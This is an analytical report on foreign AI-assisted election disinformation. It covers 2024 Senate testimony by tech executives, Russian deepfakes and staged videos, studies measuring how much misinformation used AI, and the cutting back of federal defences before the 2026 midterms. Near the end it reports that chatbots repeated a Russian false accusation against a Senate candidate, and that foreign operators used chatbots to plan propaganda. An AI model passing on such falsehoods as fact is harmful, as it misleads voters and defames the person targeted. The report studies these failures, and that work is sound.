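Smith expected the most dangerous moment to come 48 hours before the vote. His example was Slovakia, where, by his account, a Russian group released a deepfake audio recording on September 28, 2023, two days before the parliamentary election. The recording purported to be a conversation between a journalist and the leader of a large pro-European party about buying votes and stealing the election. It appeared on Telegram, from the private account of a major Slovak official's spouse. That day, a senior Russian official accused the United States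 of the kind of plot the recording seemed to reveal. Smith thought the skill lay in the whole sequence of events.

Smith did not explain how he knew that a Russian group had made the recording. The Telegram release and the Russian official's timing fit that explanation, but also fit a Slovak forgery that Moscow found useful. The recording's effect is just as uncertain. Progressive Slovakia, the party it attacked, finished about five points behind Robert Fico's Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine. That result alone can't show how many votes the recording changed, and Smith did not claim that it had decided the election. Slovakia also imposes a campaign silence in the last two days, which made it harder for the party and the press to respond, whereas an American candidate could reply at once.

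Warner thought that the 48 hours after the polls closed could be at least as dangerous if the result was close. False stories could no longer change votes by then, but they could persuade people that the count was dishonest.

Ossoff asked what would happen if a Slovak-style recording appeared in the United States. He first asked who could establish that it was fake, since the campaign that benefited might not admit it. Smith thought that AI detection and human judgment could identify a great deal, especially with video, but that companies should have confidence "approaching certainty" before they acted. Ossoff then asked what would happen if someone could show that the recording was a deepfake but nobody could decisively attribute it to a foreign actor.

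Clegg said Meta would label it so users could see that its truth was in serious question, and could also show it to fewer people. Smith said Microsoft did not have the same issue with a consumer platform, although it owns LinkedIn. But he agreed that quick labeling and public notice were essential. Walker added that Google would notify the FBI's foreign influence task force. He had told Kelly earlier that YouTube removed manipulated media and other demonstrably false and harmful material, but he did not mention removal to Ossoff.

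These answers were partly sensible, because a company can label a recording without knowing who is behind it. But a label that only casts doubt on the recording is weak when the company already knows it is fake. None of the three said how quickly his company would act. Waiting for near certainty protects genuine recordings that an embarrassed candidate might call fake, but in the last two days before an election it could also leave a false one circulating until people had voted. Audio would be a particular problem because the detection models in Smith's written testimony, which Microsoft had trained on about 200,000 examples, were for images and video.

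Several speakers hoped to make voters more skeptical. King said Estonian officials had told him they dealt with Russian propaganda by teaching the public that it was happening. Walker described "Hit Pause", a series of short YouTube videos about manipulative techniques, and said independent research had found that the effect of such videos could last for months. Smith said Microsoft's awareness campaign had reached 350 million people outside the United States, but he gave no evidence of its effect.

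Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, objected to leaving citizens to sort things out "in the hailstorm of propaganda". He said the three companies were going to invest $170 billion in AI over 18 months, and asked what they were spending to protect elections. Clegg said Meta had spent around $5 billion in the past year, but that figure seems to have covered all its safety and security work. Smith and Walker gave no figure.

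### Where to draw the line on speech

Rubio was more concerned about foreign accounts that repeat what Americans already believe, which are harder to judge than counterfeit pages. He said that opposing American involvement in Ukraine is a legitimate view, and that it does not become disinformation just because Vladimir Putin shares it and a Russian bot repeats it. He feared that even if only the bots were removed, an American who held that view would be stigmatized and could be accused of being a Russian asset.

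Rubio's main example was the New York Post's 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Starting on October 14, Twitter blocked the story and locked the newspaper's account, and Facebook reduced the story's reach. Rubio blamed these restrictions on a letter in which 51 former intelligence officials suggested that the story looked like Russian disinformation. The story was not Russian disinformation, and the letter appeared five days after the restrictions began. The example still supports his broader point that fear of foreign interference can lead platforms to suppress accurate American reporting.

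Clegg replied that Facebook had demoted the story for a few days to give independent fact-checkers time to examine it. They never did, and Facebook then restored its normal circulation. Meta had since stopped demoting stories before fact-checkers had reviewed them. That change addresses the laptop case, but not Rubio's other example, the theory that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. People once dismissed that theory as false, and US intelligence agencies later took it seriously. Under the policy in Clegg's written testimony, Meta still showed a story lower in people's feeds if fact-checkers rated it false, so it could still demote a true story if they were mistaken.

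Cotton thought the committee had its priorities wrong. He considered memes and YouTube videos a minor threat compared with what foreign governments could do, such as deleting voter registration files or cutting off the electricity in a large city on election day. He also argued that American platforms had far more power than Russian agents over what voters saw, so their treatment of the laptop story was worse interference than anything the agents had posted. He mocked the alarm over AI-generated memes of Trump rescuing ducks and geese, and Smith agreed that the memes did not worry him. When Clegg distinguished playful uses of AI from dangerous ones, Cotton asked who would draw the line.

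Cotton was right that the platforms have greater reach, and his question about where to draw the line is serious. But a small operation can still do harm, and Warner answered him with the example of Russia's 2016 attempt to start a violent confrontation in Texas. The duck memes were also a poor test of the committee's concern about foreign interference, since Cotton did not suggest that a foreign government had made them.

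King wanted the companies to ask whether material was foreign, not whether it was true. "One man's truth is another man's propaganda," he said, and he did not want companies or the government to decide which was which. His rule would let Americans say false things while still allowing action against a foreign intelligence service. But foreign origin is hard to prove, because a Russian operator can work through a server in the United States. If companies could act only on material proven to be foreign, they could not act on an anonymous deepfake like the one in Ossoff's hypothetical.

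Meta's rule for removing covert networks avoids some of this difficulty. Its *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) says that its investigators "focus on behavior, not content", whether the networks are foreign or domestic. Meta can therefore remove a Russian network that praises an American's opinion and leave the American's post alone. The rule would not have caught the Tenet Media commentators, who posted under their own names. Meta also did not rely on behavior alone, since it banned RT as an organization. Walker said Google depended more on content and on technical data about files because it had less information about user behavior than a social network does. That puts Google at greater risk of suppressing genuine American speech that resembles foreign propaganda, the risk Ossoff raised.

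Collins proposed leaving posts up and labeling their country of origin, perhaps with an "R" for Russia. Readers could then judge the argument knowing that it had not come from "Joe, down the street". This idea interfered with speech less than any other at the hearing. Smith called it "really interesting" but wanted to begin by giving American organizations credentials and protecting those credentials from removal. Collins's label would work better for open state media than for covert accounts, which hide their location. A wrong label could also damage an American's reputation, and a disguised Russian account could look more trustworthy because it had no label. Platforms have had trouble even with easier cases. Issue One's *Flood the Gap* says that Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube have pledged to label state-backed accounts and advertisements but often fail to do so.

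Lankford raised another form of foreign influence, in which a platform's owner controls what people see. He cited a comparison of what Instagram and TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, showed Americans aged 35 and under. Instagram had 11 times as much content about the Uyghurs, a minority whom China has persecuted, and 180 times as much about the Hong Kong protests. These gaps are suspicious but don't prove that China ordered them, since the two services may have attracted people with different interests. On algorithms in general, Clegg favored giving users more control and publishing more about how ranking works. Later, when Ossoff asked how Meta's choices differed from a newspaper's editorial judgment, Clegg said that Meta did not generate the content. Warner rejected that defense because Meta's algorithms still influence what people see and how much of it.

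### What Smith asked of Congress

Smith did not want to leave everything to the companies. "We need laws," he told Bennet, and he said the country had a shortage of decisions, not of debate. In his written testimony, Smith asked Congress to:

- pass a "deepfake fraud statute" that would let federal and state law enforcement prosecute AI-generated fraud and scams;
- require companies that provide AI systems to label synthetic content with the best available tools for recording its origin;
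- pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill against materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertisements, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.

He also praised a provision in the committee's intelligence bill to protect the technology that verifies where AI-altered media came from. These measures could help against domestic fraud and deceptive campaign advertising, but they would have done much less against the Russian operations the committee was examining, because the operators often didn't use AI and could ignore an American labeling rule.

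Warner recalled a large Senate meeting on AI at which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked which of the assembled executives thought the field needed regulation, and everybody raised a hand. Warner had about half a dozen bipartisan AI bills, some of them aimed at people who remove watermarks, and had watched that support disappear. "Everybody is for it in theory until you see words on the page," he said. The companies would then object that a bill would slow innovation or let China get ahead.

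The complaint does not fully apply to Smith, who had endorsed a bill that already had a text. But that bill would have put little burden on Microsoft, because it dealt with deceptive political advertisements and not with how companies build AI. The labeling requirement would have applied to Microsoft directly, but the company already attached content credentials to images from its most popular consumer tools. At the hearing, Clegg and Walker did not name a bill they wanted Congress to pass. Warner also criticized Congress, saying its record of passing laws on social media and AI was "virtually zero", with the possible exception of TikTok.

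## What became of the warnings and promises

### The last days of the campaign

Smith had expected the greatest danger in the 48 hours before the vote, but the false videos about voting began well before that. On October 24, 12 days before the election, a fake video spread on X showing someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up those marked for Trump. Members of the public reported it, and local officials and police debunked it within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*. The next day ODNI (2024), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems, jointly attributed it to Russian actors without mentioning AI. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's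 Media Forensics Hub, traced the video to Storm-1516, partly because the group had launched earlier stories from the same X account.

A second video appeared on October 31. A man claimed to be a Haitian who had arrived six months earlier and was voting for Harris in two Georgia counties, and he held up several driver's licenses with the same photograph. The agencies attributed the video to Russia within a day, again without mentioning AI, but outside experts did check for it. *Video shows Haitians who claim they're voting for Harris* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that Hany Farid, who had also examined the hit-and-run video, found no sign of AI and called this one "simply staged". The man's eyes moved back and forth as if he were reading a script. The American whose X account first carried the video told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it.

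AI probably played a part in a fake interview about Arizona. On November 4, the day before the vote, ODNI and its partner agencies called Russia "the most active threat" and described two new fabrications. One was an article claiming that officials across the swing states were planning fraud. The other was a video interview with a supposed insider who said that Arizona was creating fake overseas ballots and changing the voter rolls to help Harris. The agencies did not say how the Russians made the video, but Lead Stories (2024) ran it through the detection service TrueMedia.org, where three tools found substantial evidence of AI-generated audio and a human analyst confirmed that someone had manipulated the video. Such tools make mistakes, so this is good evidence but not proof. Arizona's secretary of state had rejected the claim before the agencies issued their statement.

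The most disruptive event on Election Day was a series of bomb hoaxes. They targeted polling places in Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Wisconsin, according to The News International's *Russian-linked hoax bomb threats target battleground polling places*. Two sites in Fulton County, Georgia, closed for about 30 minutes. The FBI (2024) said that many of the threats appeared to come from Russian email domains and that none was credible. Georgia's secretary of state went further and said the threats there came from Russia. But an email domain only identifies the service a sender used, and anyone trying to frame Russia could have chosen a Russian one. Neither the FBI nor the secretary of state mentioned AI, and a threatening email doesn't require it. A video that day falsely showed Harris supporters assaulting a Trump voter at a Wisconsin polling place. Linvill's team considered it another Russian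 fake, and nobody reported AI in it.

Smith was right that Russia would press harder as the vote approached, but his 48-hour window was too narrow. The Pennsylvania and Georgia videos both came before it, and nothing during it resembled the Slovak recording he had described. Microsoft's MTAC had made a better forecast on October 23, when it said it expected AI to be "a small subset" of the manipulation in the final days.

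Warner's warning about the 48 hours after the polls closed was never really tested. He had worried about a close result that people could dispute, but Trump declared victory early on November 6 and Harris congratulated him the same day. Linvill explains in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (Tuquero, 2024) that Russia's late material was meant to create doubt if Trump lost, which made it useless once he had won. On November 6, Storm-1516 had already returned to the subject of Ukraine, with a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers shooting and burning a dummy dressed as Trump. A narrow Harris victory would have been a much harder test, because false stories about Pennsylvania, Georgia and Arizona were already circulating.

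CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said malicious activity had no material effect on the security of election infrastructure. Her statement did not address what voters believed. Linvill thought Russia had played "only a marginal role" in the outcome, while Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, said it was impossible to tell whether such campaigns changed how people voted. Smith's position is safer because nobody had measured the campaigns' effect on votes.

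### How much of the misinformation used AI

The best-known figure came from Meta, where Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during major elections in the United States, India, Britain and elsewhere. The figure came from ratings by Meta's outside fact-checking partners (Axios, *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, 2024).

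Meta's figure of less than 1% is a share of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, apparently on any subject, not just elections. If a tenth of that misinformation was political, AI could have accounted for nearly 10% of the political part and still made up less than 1% of the total. The figure also leaves out posts that no fact-checker reviewed and text that nobody recognized as AI-written. It covers only Meta's services, and Clegg noted that the Russian videos about the US election had appeared on X and Telegram.

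Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. The refusals show that many people wanted such images, but some surely wanted them for jokes, and others could have used a less restrictive tool instead.

Independent counts also found that AI was a small part of the problem. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, collected 941 viral falsehoods about the election and found AI in 6% of them, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, used in 147 cases, was to make a false claim without offering evidence. The collection contains what the staff noticed, so it favors falsehoods that had already spread widely. It also gives a claim seen by millions the same weight as one seen by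 thousands.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that Wired had gathered. They judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. Some were parodies, and one candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They argued that the hard part is getting people to see and believe a falsehood, and that AI does little to help with that. The hit-and-run story about Harris fits that argument.

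Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that 78 was a surprisingly low number and that the database might have many gaps. The database also wrongly included at least one video, which Wired had listed as AI but which used a hired actor. Similarly, a Microsoft (2024) blog post summarizing MTAC's October report introduced the fake park ranger video as an example of "AI-enhanced deepfake videos", although the report described it as staged.

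*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate. It analyzed 24.7 million election-related posts from July to September 2024 and classified about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. Ten percent of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images. But the study measured AI content of every kind, so an obvious cartoon of Trump with a duck would count as much as a forged photograph. Its data also end five weeks before the vote.

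The figure for text is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues used a detection model that scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure combining missed cases and false alarms. That is a good score on a test set where half the posts are AI-written, but people wrote almost all the posts on X. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the human posts, about 240,000 of the roughly 340,000 posts it flagged would be false alarms.

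These results are compatible. AI images were common on X, but most well-known election falsehoods did not depend on them. None of the four counts measured whether AI content was more persuasive than other content.

### What the companies and the government gave up

Meta's reassuring figure depended on a fact-checking program that the company soon ended in the United States. Its *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet* had listed an "industry-leading global fact-checking network" among the company's safeguards, and Clegg had relied on that network at the hearing when Rubio asked about the laptop story. On January 7, 2025, days after Meta announced Clegg's departure, Mark Zuckerberg said the company would drop its American fact-checkers because they had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The fact-checkers replied that they had only added information and that Meta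 alone decided what to demote or remove.

Meta replaced fact-checkers with community notes, which users write and which appear when people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. A note adds context but does not reduce a post's circulation. The change removes the danger Rubio raised, that a mistaken fact-checker could bury a true story. It also removes the option Clegg offered Ossoff, at least in its old form. Notes need time to gather ratings, which is a weakness in the last two days of a campaign. Meta kept its separate work against covert networks, and in May 2025 it reported removing operations from China, Iran and Romania.

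Walker had told Ossoff that Google would report a suspicious recording to the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the bureau had set up in 2017. On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force. She wrote in a memo that this would free resources for more urgent priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers.

Other offices followed:

- CISA put employees who had worked on election misinformation on leave in early 2025 and stopped funding the center through which state and local election offices shared information about threats. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had said the agency had strayed far from its mission.
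- The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025. Marco Rubio, the committee's former vice chairman and by then secretary of state, accused the office and its predecessor of silencing Americans.
- Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated ODNI's election work. She considered it redundant and moved its core functions elsewhere in ODNI.

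Rubio's decision fits the fears for American speech that he expressed at the hearing. But the offices had also done work that involved no judgment about Americans' opinions. The statements on the Pennsylvania and Georgia videos identified a foreign culprit within a day and contained no requests for companies to remove anything.

By October 2026, critics were describing the consequences. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the midterms. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the American system could adapt as fast as foreign capabilities were growing. The administration still acknowledged some foreign threats. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms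 Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, Trump warned in a televised address in July 2026 that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack, and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. His concern was much closer to Cotton's concern at the hearing about attacks on voting systems than to Warner's about propaganda.

The Tech Accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. In April 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was still urging platforms to renew their 2024 election promises (The American Prospect, 2026). Some companies continued on their own. In September 2026 Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms, but a company's own policy does not commit it to one of the accord's more useful promises, sharing what it detects with other companies.

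### The October 2025 hearing

A year after Warner pressed the companies to do more, the Senate Commerce Committee criticized them for having done too much. On October 29, 2025, its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, questioned Neil Potts of Meta and Markham Erickson of Google about "jawboning", informal pressure by officials on private companies to suppress speech. Lima-Strong (2025) reproduces the session in *Transcript*.

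Most of the complaints concerned COVID-19 posts and the Biden administration. Potts said the pressure had been wrong and Meta regretted not speaking out more forcefully, but that the company had made its own decisions. He presented the end of fact-checking as part of a return to free expression. Erickson would not express regret and said Google had often refused the administration's requests.

Cruz then turned to elections and a video YouTube had removed, which showed both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump alleging election fraud. YouTube had also given the video's creator a strike, a penalty that can lead to the loss of a channel. It later restored the video but stopped the creator from earning money on it. Erickson said YouTube had removed claims of widespread fraud after the states certified the 2020 result because such claims could cause real-world harm, and had dropped the policy once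 the danger passed. Cruz asked him to name one mistake Google had made, and Erickson did not name any.

The case strongly supported Cruz. The video recorded what two presidential candidates had actually said, and a rule that covered it was too broad. The case was also purely domestic, unlike the Russian forgeries the Intelligence Committee had discussed.

The hearings differed partly because Republicans had won the Senate in 2024 and a different committee was asking the questions, although Rubio and Cotton had already made similar complaints in front of Warner. The Democrats in October 2025 were not asking for more removals either. Maria Cantwell of Washington wanted the committee to question Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, about his threats against broadcasters.

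Cruz planned a bill to let Americans seek redress when officials pressure a platform into silencing them. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge supported more transparency but warned that a badly written law could interfere with legitimate contacts between government and companies. A law that made officials afraid to call a platform could permanently end the contact that *Murthy v. Missouri* had interrupted, unless it exempted warnings about foreign operations.

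### Smith's bills and California's laws

Congress had enacted none of Smith's three requests by the time of Cruz's hearing. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act cleared a Senate committee in May 2024 but died when that Congress ended, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced it in 2025. Lawmakers had not passed his deepfake fraud statute either. Cantwell was still promoting a labeling proposal with Marsha Blackburn that would let people trace where content came from. The main federal law on deepfakes since the hearing, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent and does not address elections.

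States had moved faster. Twenty had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2024, and two of these states banned the deepfakes even if they were labeled, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. The American Prospect found that most of the state laws only require political actors to disclose their use of AI.

California went further, with laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the day before the hearing, where Cotton attacked them. One restricted the distribution of deceptive election content around a vote, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Harris's voice, sued over both. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within weeks and ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that the first violated the First Amendment and that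 the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The case did not cover a third law, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

The rulings support Cotton's objection that someone would have to decide which jokes were dangerous. They had little effect on foreign operations, which could ignore California law anyway.

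### Foreign AI use before the 2026 midterms

The evidence that AI helps propagandists produce more is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more persuasive. After the 2024 election, Clegg wrote that AI had made covert networks only slightly more productive. In 2025 Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues published a study of DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. After the site began using generative AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. However, readers' opinions of articles in a survey are weak evidence of any effect on their votes.

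By the autumn of 2026, all three countries discussed at the hearing were using AI in disinformation aimed at the midterms, according to independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence cited by Drozdiak (2026) in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. Russia was the most aggressive. Foreign operators had also used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it was unclear whether these were for the midterms.

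Warner, no longer the committee's chairman but still its top Democrat, called this use of AI "a significant evolution in the threat". He worried that the tools could help foreign governments plan operations, choose audiences and work out how to make their interference more effective. In 2024 he had been struck mainly by counterfeit news pages. His new worry is reasonable, but it is about what the tools can do, and he cited no voter they had influenced.

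The best-documented case was a video that appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, an already familiar group, and judged that it was probably AI-generated. Bond (2026) also reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections.

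The accusation in the Talarico video closely resembled the one against Walz in 2024. Brandt puts the video's audience at more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account. The Walz video drew far more in about the same time, so AI evidently did not guarantee a larger audience. The comparison shows little else, because Walz was running for national office and X acted quickly against the Talarico video.

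The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary in Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. The 2024 testimony had described nothing similar. Brandt attributed this to a "data void", a period in which a false story is already online but reliable reporting about it is not. She thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident.

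In 2024, Kelly had asked Walker whether a Google search could lead people to a counterfeit news page. Two years later, a Google product was giving a Russian falsehood as an answer. Microsoft had acknowledged in September 2026 that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". Neither company responded to NewsGuard's questions about Talarico. NewsGuard's test showed that the chatbots would repeat the accusation, but it did not measure how many Texans asked them about it or whether anyone voted differently because of the answer.
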